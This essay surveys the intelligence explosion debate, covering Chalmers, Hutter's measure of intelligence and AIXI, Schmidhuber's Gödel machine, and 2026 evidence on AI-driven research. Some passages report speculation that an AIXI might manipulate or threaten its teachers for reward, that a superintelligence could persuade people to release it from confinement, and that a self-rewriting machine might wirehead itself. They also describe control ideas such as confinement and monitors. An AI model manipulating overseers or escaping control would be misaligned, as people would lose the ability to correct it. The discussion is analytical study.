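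A second set of data comes from OpenAI. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures that Pachocki had released for 13 OpenAI models, all measured on the same private sample of the company's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

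The timing fits the idea that AI has begun to speed up its own development, but ordinary human effort could also explain it. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recalls that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that one of its executives had described the model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that fixes a long-standing problem, applies its accumulated ideas and then uses its spare computing power would produce the same bend in the curve.

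METR's result for Anthropic also has another possible explanation. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on the same forum, the pseudonymous nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models had a twofold acceleration in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistance then, because AI agents were not good enough. Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 looks similar, so it may reflect the same one-off improvement, arriving later. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, also found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared. One of its four measures showed none, perhaps because that test gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

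If the improvement was a one-off, progress should continue at the new rate, as nostalgebraist says OpenAI's did after 2024. If proportionality holds and the gains compound, the rate should rise repeatedly. By December 2026 each company's curve had at most one clear bend. Given this evidence, it is hard to maintain that machines cannot contribute to designing their successors. But the evidence does not yet show that they will do so in the proportion Chalmers's argument requires, and Thorstad's doubt about the later generations is still reasonable.

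### What could still prevent it

Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles to his conclusion into three groups. Structural obstacles would prevent any capacity from amplifying itself for long, because intelligence may have a ceiling close to the human level, humans may be unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves, or returns may diminish. He thought diminishing returns were the most serious structural obstacle. Correlation obstacles would mean that some capacity does explode but little else that anyone cares about increases with it. Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which leave the capacity in place but stop anyone from using it.

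The correlation between G and H has also become a practical question. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts of the length of tasks AI can complete against data that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from benchmarks gave task lengths 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Naam also found that the gap was widening. If this is right, skill at well-defined problems has grown much faster than the ability to do messy real work, which is the kind of weak connection between G and H that Chalmers had worried about. This would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though, if AI research turns out to consist largely of well-defined problems.

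Chalmers divided defeaters into situational ones, such as disasters and resource shortages, and motivational ones, which he considered most likely. He thought there was a reasonable case that the capacities existed and that energy would last for many generations of machines, so the remaining question was whether anyone would choose to use those capacities. People might lose the wish to build AI+ as it drew closer, or governments might prevent it by legal, financial or military means. AI+ systems might also refuse to create successors, because people had designed them to refuse or because they saw that a successor would not be in their interests.

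Chalmers was not confident that any of this would happen. When he raised the subject at the West Point military academy, cadets and staff generally agreed that the United States would not block the research, because a foreign power would then develop the technology first. A single AI+ that strongly valued creating greater machines might also be enough to set off the process, if it came before others that could restrain it.

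By 2026 people inside the industry were proposing deliberate restraint. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for developers to coordinate on the pace of frontier AI, and Anthropic expects its figures for AI-led research to change if they do. Pachocki published OpenAI's loss data partly to give such efforts a shared scientific basis. The West Point reasoning still applies, because a company that slows down alone has to trust its rivals.

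### Constraining what machines value

If nothing stops the process, much will depend on the machines' values. Chalmers expected disaster if a powerful AI+ had the wrong values, even if they were not hostile. If a system valued scientific progress but was neutral about human existence, people would have no reason to expect to survive in the long run. Chalmers leaned towards David Hume's view that a system with any level of intelligence can have any values, so he did not count on intelligence to produce the right ones.

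Chalmers preferred to start with emulated or enhanced humans, who would keep roughly human values, with familiar faults. But he doubted that this route would succeed first, so he also considered how to give values to other kinds of AI. People who program an AI directly can write its goals into it, while those who produce one by learning or evolution can only influence the result, by choosing the starting point and the process and by rewarding some actions over others. Evolution worried him most, because systems selected for reproducing themselves have little reason to defer to another species.

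Choosing the values is also delicate. A machine whose goal is to fulfil human values might do so by changing them. A machine that values the same things as humans might compete with them for those things. And good values in the first generation may not last until AI++, for example if a crisis forces a machine to create a powerful successor before getting the successor's values right.

Yudkowsky had proposed designing AI with a mathematical proof that it and all its successors would stay benign. Chalmers thought this was a good ideal but an unlikely route to the first AI. He suggested the more modest approach of making the first AI and AI+ systems strongly averse to creating further systems, then studying them before deciding whether to permit the next generation. He admitted that this was far from foolproof.

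Some commentators preferred other kinds of control. Hanson wanted machines to be law-abiding and bound by contracts, whatever their values. Chalmers answered in the original paper that the laws of much more powerful beings might protect humans no better than human laws protect ants. Ben Goertzel proposed an "AI Nanny", a mildly superhuman system that would detect and prevent attempts to build anything more dangerous. Chalmers took the idea seriously but objected that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, so someone would probably build a more intelligent ordinary AI first.

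Chalmers also recommended isolating early AI in a simulated world, with no communication and as little information about humans as possible, because a superintelligence that had read human texts could work out how to persuade someone to let it out. He did not expect confinement to hold an AI++, but he thought it would give people time to observe weaker systems.

AI developers have done almost the opposite. They train their models on enormous amounts of human writing, let the models act on the developers' own computer systems, and rely on monitoring to catch what goes wrong. IT之家 reports that the real-time monitor at Anthropic blocked about one in 47,000 of the more than a billion decisions AI agents made there in August 2026.

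## Hutter on what intelligence is and whether it can explode

Chalmers argued that intelligence might explode, but he did not settle what intelligence is. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) wrote that Chalmers's paper "cleverly circumvents" a definition, though he agreed with almost everything else in it. He mostly accepted Chalmers's approach of arguing from capacities that go along with intelligence. But he could not tell from this argument what a society of such minds would be like, or whether anyone would be able to notice the explosion.

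Hutter therefore used "singularity" only for an infinite change in some observable quantity in finite time, which he, like Chalmers, expected physics to prevent. An intelligence explosion, by his definition, did not have to be infinite. He imagined a virtual world full of competing software agents, perhaps starting with emulations of human brains. He called its inhabitants "insiders" and ordinary biological humans "outsiders".

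### Speed and intelligence

If the computers running this world got faster and everything in it sped up equally, the insiders would not notice, because their thoughts and surroundings would keep pace with each other. If they could see out, the outside world would seem to slow down. In Yudkowsky's calculation, where each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last, they would live through an endless future while the outside world seemed to stop. Speed would have exploded without anyone becoming more intelligent.

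Speeding up only the agent gives it more time to think between observations. Hutter expected its decisions to be better reasoned but based on less information for each hour of its own thinking. Speeding up only the environment gives the agent more information per action and less time to process it. He compared this to having very slow colleagues become faster. You would get more done, but from your point of view you might as well have been slowed down. He suspected that both kinds of gain have limits, because an agent can process only so much information and extract only so much from what it has.

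A society could also use the extra computing power to add inhabitants instead of speeding them up. No individual would then become more intelligent, but the society might, just as an ant colony seems more intelligent than an ant. Hutter doubted that such gains would continue indefinitely, and saw no clear link between the number of people making a decision and its quality. He found an explosion implausible without extra computing power, even if the algorithms improved.

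That last judgement may underrate software. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report with Hutter among its fourteen authors, estimates that better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. The computing power that a dollar buys has grown only about 1.5-fold a year. A fixed stock of computers could therefore do much more each year, as long as algorithms kept improving.

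Hutter admitted that speed and intelligence are hard to distinguish. A faster computer lets a chess program search further ahead and play better moves, while many learning programs stop improving no matter how much computing power they get. But he did not think speed alone could explain intelligence, since humans are more intelligent than dogs without being faster.

### What outsiders would see

In what Hutter called an inward explosion, the insiders turn a fixed amount of matter into better and better computers until they reach the limits of physics. Outsiders could at first record events and replay them in slow motion, though they would fall further and further behind. Later they could measure only coarse statistical properties, as with a hot gas. Hutter also used information theory to argue that a society of growing intelligence might look more and more like random noise to outsiders,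 because an efficient society has good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data is indistinguishable from noise.

The insiders could slow down and explain themselves, but a human brain can absorb only a limited amount. Brain implants would not help for long either, because the artificial part would keep growing until the biological part was unnecessary.

The argument about noise proves less than Hutter suggested, because outsiders who could not read the insiders' data could still judge the insiders by their products. Hutter expected the insiders to send out blueprints for better computers and factories, and a series of astonishing machines would be fairly good evidence of intelligence.

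In an outward explosion, the computers stay equally efficient but take up more and more matter. Outsiders then have to compete for that matter with more capable rivals. Hutter thought they could only flee, and eventually could not even do that, because only the speed of light limits how fast the virtual world could expand. An inward explosion need not threaten them this way because it takes nothing more from the outside world. He thought the technology of his time was growing in both directions. Outward growth now seems to be faster, since Genewein and colleagues estimate that spending on computing hardware grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the amount of computing each dollar buys grows 1.5-fold.

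Hanson, another of Chalmers's commentators, called Hutter's paper the best of the replies apart from his own. He wrote in *Hutter on Singularity* that he had not learned much from it, but that Hutter was "relatively savvy on social issues". Hanson objected to the sharp breaks in Hutter's account. Foragers living near farmers, and farmers living near industrial cities, found the faster society increasingly hard to understand, but never impossible. He also argued that a faster economy need not take everyone's land. Farmers displaced foragers quickly because farming needs land, whereas industry needs much less and has left most farms in place. If the new economy also needs little land, older ways of life could last for many of its doubling times.

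This is less reassuring than it sounds, because Hutter's paper cites Hanson's own estimate that an economy of superhuman machines might double every month, or even every week. At the monthly rate, thirty doublings would take two and a half years. Hanson's examples also involve only people, who all have the same kind of brain, so they are weak evidence of how well humans could follow something much more intelligent.

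### A formula for intelligence

To ask whether intelligence itself explodes, Hutter needed a way to measure it, and he already had one. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and distilled them into one: the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, was then working at IDSIA. Their formula turns this definition into a number:

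Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. It can be anything that chooses an action on the basis of what has happened so far, including a person pressing buttons.
- μ is an environment, a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward. A game, a puzzle or an exam can all take this form.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
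- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10. Legg and Hutter give a polynomial that also fits the four numbers but continues with 58, which would count as wrong on an intelligence test. Agents that favor simple patterns score higher under the formula because it gives simple environments more weight.

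The score also depends on breadth. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well scores higher because it can learn a little in almost any environment.

Speed plays no part in Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. The agent and the environment take turns, so a slow thinker loses nothing, although in the physical world the environment usually keeps changing while an agent thinks. Legg and Hutter also deliberately left efficiency out. They argued that if a rat could solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. The measure therefore already includes the distinction Hutter later drew between speed and intelligence.

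AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. At each step it considers every computable environment consistent with its experience so far, giving more weight to simpler ones. It then works out how much future reward each course of action would bring on average and takes the first action of the best one. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K for every environment. AIXI's top score is to be expected, since Legg and Hutter derived the measure from earlier work on AIXI. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis by the computer scientist Jan Leike, calls the corresponding theorem unsurprising for much the same reason.

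### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter's formula therefore needs a "reference machine", an idealised computer that can run any program, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program on that machine. To see why this matters, suppose that only three environments exist: a lever that always pays out, a game that rewards alternating between two buttons, and chess. Their shortest programs are one, two and three bits long, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Suppose also that there are two agents, a general learner and a chess computer.

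| | Weight | Reversed weight | Learner's reward | Chess computer's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever | 1/2 | 1/8 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Alternating game | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Chess | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Score with the first weights | | | 0.6125 | 0.2625 |
| Score with the reversed weights | | | 0.3125 | 0.525 |

With the first set of weights, the learner scores more than twice as much as the chess computer. When the weights are reversed, the chess computer scores much higher than the learner, although neither agent has changed. The reversed weights would come from a reference machine that has the rules of chess built in as its shortest command and needs a longer program for the lever.

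Legg and Hutter knew about this problem but hoped it would be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machine was simple. They had some reason to hope, because any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine alters every K by a limited number of bits. But each bit doubles or halves a weight, and in the example, a two-bit change in the complexities of chess and the lever is enough to flip the ranking.

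Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the real measure has the same weakness in an extreme form. They take an ordinary AIXI and construct an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent starts with AIXI's first action, and maximum reward forever if it starts with any other. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment, say, 99% of the total weight. This AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.99, whatever it does afterwards.

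A second construction uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent keeps to a chosen habit, but never gives reward again once the agent deviates. With enough weight on this environment, any habit, even doing nothing, scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI that starts with these weights as its beliefs will stick to the habit as long as it expects some reward from it. If the habit is a bad one, this AIXI scores near the bottom of any ordinary scale. It never learns that deviating would not end its rewards, because it never deviates. A program that only predicts avoids this trap because it sees the right answer after every guess.

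In 2012 Hutter called this definition of intelligence "objective, complete, and universal". Leike and Hutter later concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

These machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter suggested treating them as unnatural, but nobody has found a principled way to say which machines are natural. Requiring short translation programs does not help, because someone first has to choose the machine to translate to and from. The measure remains useful for broad comparisons, since a general learner would still score higher than Deep Blue if the reference machine were an everyday programming language. But the argument for an explosion concerns how much each generation improves on the last, and that amount can change with the reference machine.

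### Whether intelligence has a ceiling

No agent can score higher than AIXI, and even AIXI scores less than 1. This seems to rule out an intelligence explosion. Hutter tested the idea by considering a world that consists only of tic-tac-toe, where a perfect strategy exists and is easy to learn. Nobody in that world can become more intelligent than a player who uses this strategy, and faster computers would only play the same perfect games sooner.

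Chess also has a perfect strategy, which is to search every line of play to the end, but it takes far too much computing to be practical. Programs can keep getting closer to perfect play without reaching it. Suppose perfect play counts as intelligence 1, and the best program at time t has intelligence t. The best program's intelligence then approaches 1 as t does, without exploding. But the same programs, playing the same moves, could instead be scored by 1/(1−I), where I is the original score. A program at 0.9 would then score 10 and one at 0.99 would score 100, and the scores would go to infinity as t approaches 1.

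Hutter thought that the original scale was closer to what people mean by intelligence, and that the infinity in this case was only mathematical. The example is still awkward for both sides, because Chalmers had conceded that an explosion on one scale can disappear on another, and Hutter showed that a change of scale can also create one. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), by the AI researcher Toby Walsh, simply supposes that someone can measure intelligence on an "appropriate and reasonable scale". *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), which Hutter wrote with Tom Everitt and Gary Lea, lists the measurement problem among the objections to a singularity and cites Hutter's 2012 paper as the source.

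A ceiling on the score need not limit what intelligence can do. Among agents that are all close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which survive, just as a fraction of a second can decide a race, though Hutter called this analogy weak. The more important question is how far below the ceiling humans are. If they are close to it, machines with enormous computing power would be more intelligent than people but not incomprehensibly so, and people could follow recordings of them in slow motion. Hutter doubted this but could not rule it out. By 2026, writing with Genewein and other colleagues, he took the firmer view that AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together.

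### Competition and the value of a life

Hutter thought people could give the first such machines all sorts of goals, but that "ultimately we will lose control" because the machines will build further machines. He expected computing power to stay scarce, since the insiders would use up however much they had. Those that happened to want more would get more and spread, while the others died out. Before long, he argued, most insiders would be agents whose goal was to compete for resources, and they would hold back from hostility only when it suited them. He pointed out that economic competition has replaced most war because modern weapons make war a loss for both sides. He expected such a world to be neither heaven nor hell, with the agents enjoying the fight when they won and hating it when they lost.

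Selection is enough to produce all of this, provided that many independent agents can copy themselves with variations and keep what they win. The machines need not be malicious, or even work out for themselves that resources are useful. Hutter allowed that a world with a single mind, or with a powerful government that quickly removed violators, could be more peaceful. But it might have to give up privacy and much individual freedom, and he compared such societies to anthills, beehives and flocks of sheep. Today's AI systems do not obviously meet his conditions, because companies decide which models to copy and keep the income themselves.

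Hutter reasoned that if selection keeps favouring more intelligent agents, they will come to resemble AIXI as closely as their computing power allows, so mathematicians could learn about a distant future by studying AIXI now. He tentatively concluded that an AIXI would probably listen to a teacher, copy itself if copies served its goals, and manipulate or threaten its teachers to get more reward. He left open whether AIXIs would be friendly or psychopathic. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a technical flaw in this approach. AIXI considers only computable environments, and another AIXI is not computable, so no AIXI can form a correct picture of a world that contains others. A 2025 extension of the theory was meant to fix this.

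Hutter expected individual lives to lose value long before any singularity, because people value a life partly for being hard to replace, and copying a virtual person would cost almost nothing. Someone with a backup from yesterday might take up a dangerous sport, since they would lose at most a day. He wrote that governments would stop paying his salary once they could get the same research from a digital copy of him. He thought it might become ethically acceptable to freeze, modify or kill AIs at will if they were abundant or had backups, and that laws against experimenting on them might never appear.

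The part about backups fits Hutter's belief that a copy of a mind preserves the person's identity, so destroying one copy need not end anyone's life. The part about abundance is hard to square with his belief that any sufficiently intelligent system is conscious. A low replacement cost may well predict how people will treat a conscious being, but it does not make that treatment acceptable.

Hutter said little about whether any of this could be prevented. Like Chalmers, he thought the most likely obstacle was a decision not to build such machines, though he didn't consider it very likely, and he thought the point of no return might already have passed. He saw in the slow progress of climate change talks how hard it is to resist market forces. He asked "Can evolutionary forces be beaten?" in his closing remarks but did not answer the question.

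### Hutter's later work

By 2026 Hutter was working at both Google DeepMind and the Australian National University. Genewein and colleagues use his and Legg's measure of intelligence as a continuous scale, with a human-level machine below a superintelligence and AIXI at the top. They concede that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and they do not apply the measure literally. Instead, they describe a superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology.

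Genewein and colleagues also write that universal AI theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. The theory offers some support for the industry's present methods, because pretraining on huge amounts of text can be seen as a rough approximation of how AIXI predicts. They take no firm position on an intelligence explosion. One limit they list is that experiments on organisms, economies or the weather happen in real time, unless a good enough simulation can replace them. This resembles the limit on Hutter's fast agent, which has too little information.

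Genewein (2026), in *What comes after AGI?*, describes the period after human-level AI as a subject moving from philosophical speculation to empirical research and questions of governance. The longer report leaves out what Hutter's outsiders would most want to know. It places two questions beyond its scope, how superintelligences would organise themselves and what place thriving humans would have in their society, and calls the second more important and more difficult.

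Hutter took up part of that question in *Job-Less Utopia*, a 2026 book on economics. He argues that AGI and robotics will eventually end the economy's need for human labour, and that governments can tax the extra output to pay everyone an income. According to the bookseller's summary, reproduced in the forum thread *Job-Less Utopia Macroeconomics in the Age of AGI by Marcus Hutter*, he is optimistic because he expects functioning democracies to correct themselves as the displaced majority gains electoral power. He also regards the loss of meaning that many people fear as a passing cultural problem.

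This is a much more hopeful picture than the one in Hutter's 2012 paper, and the blogger Fernando Borretti finds it unconvincing. In *Review: Job-Less Utopia*, he complains that Claude seems to have written most of the book (Hutter thanks Claude as an editor and says he reviewed and approved all of the text). More seriously, Borretti asks why people who are economically useless, disarmed and under constant surveillance would keep any political power. Hutter concedes in the book that workers whom nobody needs cannot usefully strike, and that autonomous weapons would weaken the threat of revolt.

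## Schmidhuber's claim that the blueprint already existed

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that the main obstacle to human-level AI was software, and that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms. Schmidhuber thought this was out of date. In his 2012 reply, "Philosophers & Futurists, Catch Up!", he told both groups to stop going over the old questions and look at recent mathematical results. The two most important were his own Gödel machine and Hutter's search method HSEARCH.

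He had been blunter in 2011, when a blogger emailed AI experts about risk. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he wrote that "there already exists the blueprint of a Universal AI", which would solve almost all problems almost as quickly as if it already knew the best algorithm. He added that the only reason not to give up computer science was that many real-world problems are too small for this to work.

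### How a Gödel machine would rewrite itself

Most learning programs cannot change the learning procedure that a person wrote for them. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) designed a program that could change every part of itself. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who in 1931 constructed mathematical formulas that refer to themselves. The program works in four steps.

1. Engineers load an initial program. One part of it deals with the outside world by any ordinary method, however poor, and another part searches for proofs.
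2. They include axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, whatever they know about the surroundings, and a utility function. This function measures success, usually as the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life, and takes the cost of computing into account.
3. The proof searcher tries out short programs that generate proofs. It is looking for a proof that carrying out a particular rewrite now would bring higher utility than leaving the program as it is.
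4. When it finds one, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may change any of the software, including the proof searcher.

The condition in the third step is u(rewrite now) > u(keep searching). A machine that keeps searching might find a better rewrite later, so u(keep searching) includes the value of waiting. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite that passes the test "globally optimal", but it is optimal only relative to the axioms and the initial proof searcher, and only if the axioms are consistent.

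Some of these proofs could be easy. For example, doubling the speed of a subroutine is almost certainly worth the moment it takes to install the change. Schmidhuber also imagined a machine with an empty fridge at 8 pm, half an hour before the shops close. It has no time to work out the best route, but it can prove that setting off now is better than staying at home. He expected this sort of reasoning to work in an uncertain world as long as the axioms cover probability. Someone first has to write those axioms, and they must also describe everyday things such as fridges and shops.

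The same condition protects the machine's goal, because Schmidhuber allowed the machine to change its utility function only if the new one is better according to the old one. Suppose a machine is rewarded for proving theorems, and one possible rewrite would make it value collecting stamps instead. The rewrite fails because a stamp collector proves few theorems. Each proof also has to take account of all the later rewrites that the present one makes possible, so the protection extends to the machine's successors.

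Chalmers had worried that good values in the first generation might not last. The Gödel machine solves that problem in theory, but it doesn't help in choosing the values. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine gets the most reward by stimulating its pleasure centre forever, as fast as possible. Such a machine may delete its proof searcher and most of its other software.

Gödel also showed that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A Gödel machine therefore has to pass up any improvement it cannot prove useful. Schmidhuber dismissed this limit in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, writing that if no provably useful rewrite exists, "then humans will not find one either". That is a poor reply, because programmers rarely prove that a change will help. They try it and keep it if it does. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang,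 Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new testing tool for an AI that writes code. The tool may help or confuse the AI, depending on how the AI was trained, and in practice nobody can prove in advance which will happen.

### Hutter's search method and its constant

Schmidhuber suggested that a Gödel machine could initially use HSEARCH as its problem solver. HSEARCH, which Hutter described in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (2002), starts from a slow program that solves a problem, or just an exact specification of it, and divides the computer's time among three processes.

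- The first gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in order, looking for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated number of steps.
- The second also gets 10%. It works out what each of these time limits comes to for the input at hand, and keeps track of the lowest.
- The third gets 80%. It runs the program that currently has the lowest limit, first for one step, then for two, four, eight and so on, until a program finishes.

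If some program provably solves the problem within t steps, HSEARCH needs at most 5t steps, plus the time to calculate the limits, plus a constant c that does not depend on the input. Schmidhuber gives the factor as just above 1, but Hutter's 2002 paper proves a factor of 5 and could reduce it only to slightly above 4. The difference hardly matters next to c, which is roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length in bits of the proof that the fast program works.

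Suppose this proof is 1,000 bits long, which is about 125 characters of text and very short for a proof of this kind. Then c is about 10^309. Suppose also that the slow program takes n³ steps to process n items and the undiscovered fast program takes n². The table gives the number of steps each method needs, leaving out the small number needed to calculate the limits.

| Items (n) | Slow program | Fast program | HSEARCH, at most |
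|---|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 10^18 | 10^12 | 5 × 10^18 |
| 10^80 | 10^240 | 10^160 | 5 × 10^240 |
| 10^110 | 10^330 | 10^220 | about 10^309 |
| 10^160 | 10^480 | 10^320 | about 5 × 10^320 |

On a computer that carries out 10^18 steps a second, the slow program processes a million items in one second and the fast one in a microsecond. HSEARCH could need 10^291 seconds to find the fast program. It finishes the job with the slow program long before that, taking up to five seconds because it keeps stopping and restarting. It is guaranteed to be faster than the slow program only above about 10^103 items, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. In the last row, HSEARCH is within a factor of five of the best program, as Hutter proved.

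Schmidhuber's "almost all problems" is therefore technically true, because problems can be of any size and c is negligible for all but finitely many sizes. But every problem anyone will ever have is small enough for c to matter. Schmidhuber knew this. *Gödel Machines* puts the typical slowdown of such methods at far more than 10^1000, and in 2011 he called the constant "ominous". One reader of the 2011 answers thought he just liked to present his research "in its sexiest light". Hutter was more straightforward about his own method, and wrote that the large constants seemed to spoil any direct use of it.

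Schmidhuber answered that a Gödel machine need not stay slow, because it can rewrite its own proof searcher. This is true in principle, but the original searcher has to find the first proof. Hutter also reports a logical difficulty that the computer scientist Peter van Emde Boas pointed out to him. Nobody can prove HSEARCH correct within the system of axioms that it searches, because this would prove those axioms consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. A Gödel machine might have the same trouble proving that a new proof searcher is trustworthy. Neither of these results refuted Chalmers if "the right algorithms" means ones that somebody could run.

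### Contest wins and a theory of curiosity

Schmidhuber's second line of evidence was his laboratory's practical success. In 2009 its recurrent neural networks, whose connections form loops that let them carry information from one moment to the next, won several contests in reading connected handwriting. In 2011 its deep networks won a contest in recognising traffic signs, with about half as many errors as people made. In the 2012 volume *Singularity Hypotheses*, Schmidhuber attributed part of this success to hardware, because the computing power a euro could buy was growing 100- to 1,000-fold every decade.

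The contests were narrow, and winning them did not show that a network could plan or reason. But the results turned out to be much better evidence of where AI was heading than Schmidhuber's theorems. The Toronto network that started the deep learning boom in 2012 was of the same general type as the traffic-sign networks, and today's leading models are also based on neural networks.

He also had a theory of what a machine should do when nobody has given it a problem. The machine stores everything it observes and keeps trying to compress the record. Its reward is compression progress, the number of bits it saves by learning a better way to compress. For example, a machine might need 600,000 bits to store its record of some falling objects. If it then discovers that they all accelerate at the same rate, it might need only 550,000, so its reward is 50,000. Random noise gives no reward because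 it can't be compressed, and neither does a familiar pattern, because the machine has nothing more to learn from it. A curious machine therefore looks for things it cannot yet predict but can learn to predict. Schmidhuber thought this explained much of science, art and humour.

This is an attractive design for a scientist, and it needs no proofs. But a system with no other values would be close to a case that had worried Chalmers, in which a system values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence.

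### Many users, many goals

When asked in 2011 how likely it was that badly made AI would wipe out humanity, Schmidhuber answered, "Low for the next few months." He thought it highly probable that, in the next few decades, an AI would improve itself from human level or below to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days. His main reason was that some of his own group's work seemed "almost there".

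He did not think anyone could ensure that all such machines would be friendly. Attempts to have "only provably friendly AIs", he wrote, "seem doomed". Once somebody publishes working code for a self-improving machine that accepts any utility function, many users will give it different goals, some of which will conflict with human ones. Physical laws and the supply of resources will then determine which machines multiply. This argument depends on the claim that any goal can be combined with high intelligence, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis.

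Schmidhuber's argument depends on the word "only". A single Gödel machine with a well-chosen utility function would come as close to provable friendliness as any design of its time, if somebody could write the function down, but he was arguing against a policy that fails as soon as one person builds something else. One reader replied that the policy fails only after somebody has published the code, so whoever discovers it should keep it secret, and was shocked that Schmidhuber had not drawn that conclusion.

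Another reader saw a contradiction between Schmidhuber's two predictions. If a machine can become vastly superhuman in a few days, the first one to do so could stop the others, and no population of competing machines would develop. A third reader answered that the world is a big place, and that an AI with no physical means of acting might run into practical difficulties. The predictions are compatible if such difficulties delay the first machine, or if several machines become superhuman at almost the same time, but Schmidhuber did not argue for either possibility.

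He then asked which values are "good", and answered that "The survivors will define this in hindsight", because only survivors promote their values. This is plausible as a prediction about what the survivors will say, but it does not follow that they will be right. A regime that kills all its opponents can write the history books, but this does not make the killings good. If survival made values good, nobody could object to a future in which machines exterminate humanity, as long as the machines approved of it afterwards. Schmidhuber put "good" in quotation marks, so he may only have meant the prediction. In that case he gave no reason to stop trying to influence which values survive, and people may have some influence, since they write the first utility functions.

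Schmidhuber sounded more reassuring in later interviews. In 2017 he told the consulting firm BCG that superintelligent AIs would be interested mostly in other superintelligent AIs. He noted that people are more intelligent than ants but do not set out to kill them, and said that the world's ants still weigh about as much as its people. The comparison shows that indifference need not lead to extinction. But builders destroy ants' nests without a thought, and ants do well largely because they are tiny, numerous and need very little. Humans need farmland and energy, which Hutter expected the machines to compete for.

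In May 2023, soon after a public call for a pause in AI development, Schmidhuber told *The Guardian* that fears about AI were misplaced. *'Father of AI' says tech fears misplaced* (2023) quotes him on a moratorium: "You cannot stop it". He argued that countries with different goals would not take part, much as he had argued in 2011 about users. This is a reason to doubt that a moratorium would hold, but it doesn't support his claim that the fears are misplaced.

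### Testing instead of proof

For two decades nobody built a practical Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) dates the first feasible versions to the arrival of agents based on large language models, which can read and edit program code. Zhang and colleagues built the best-known of these, the Darwin Gödel Machine, which uses a test where the original design required a proof.

Their system starts with a single coding agent, made up of a language model and an ordinary program that gives it tools and instructions. In each round, the system picks an agent from an archive, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies records of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own program. The new agent then takes a coding test, and it enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if its score has fallen.

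After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a sample from SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gave themselves better editing tools and began attempting a task several times and choosing the best result. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, progress soon tapered off. A version without the archive also did worse. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their own parents, so keeping only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

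The system improved only part of itself, because it could not change the language model or the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive. The improvements carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the run, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the improved one 59.5%. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the improved agent solved only 33.0%, so its ability depended heavily on a model that other people had trained.

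Zhang and colleagues assumed that an agent that codes better will also be better at improving itself. Wang, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, tested this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026). On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the scores that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine had a correlation of only 0.29 with the best results an agent's descendants later achieved, where 1 would be a perfect match. Wang and colleagues instead judged each agent by the combined success rate of the agent and all its descendants, which raised the correlation to 0.78. To keep the comparison fair, they left out the results most directly related to the one they were predicting.

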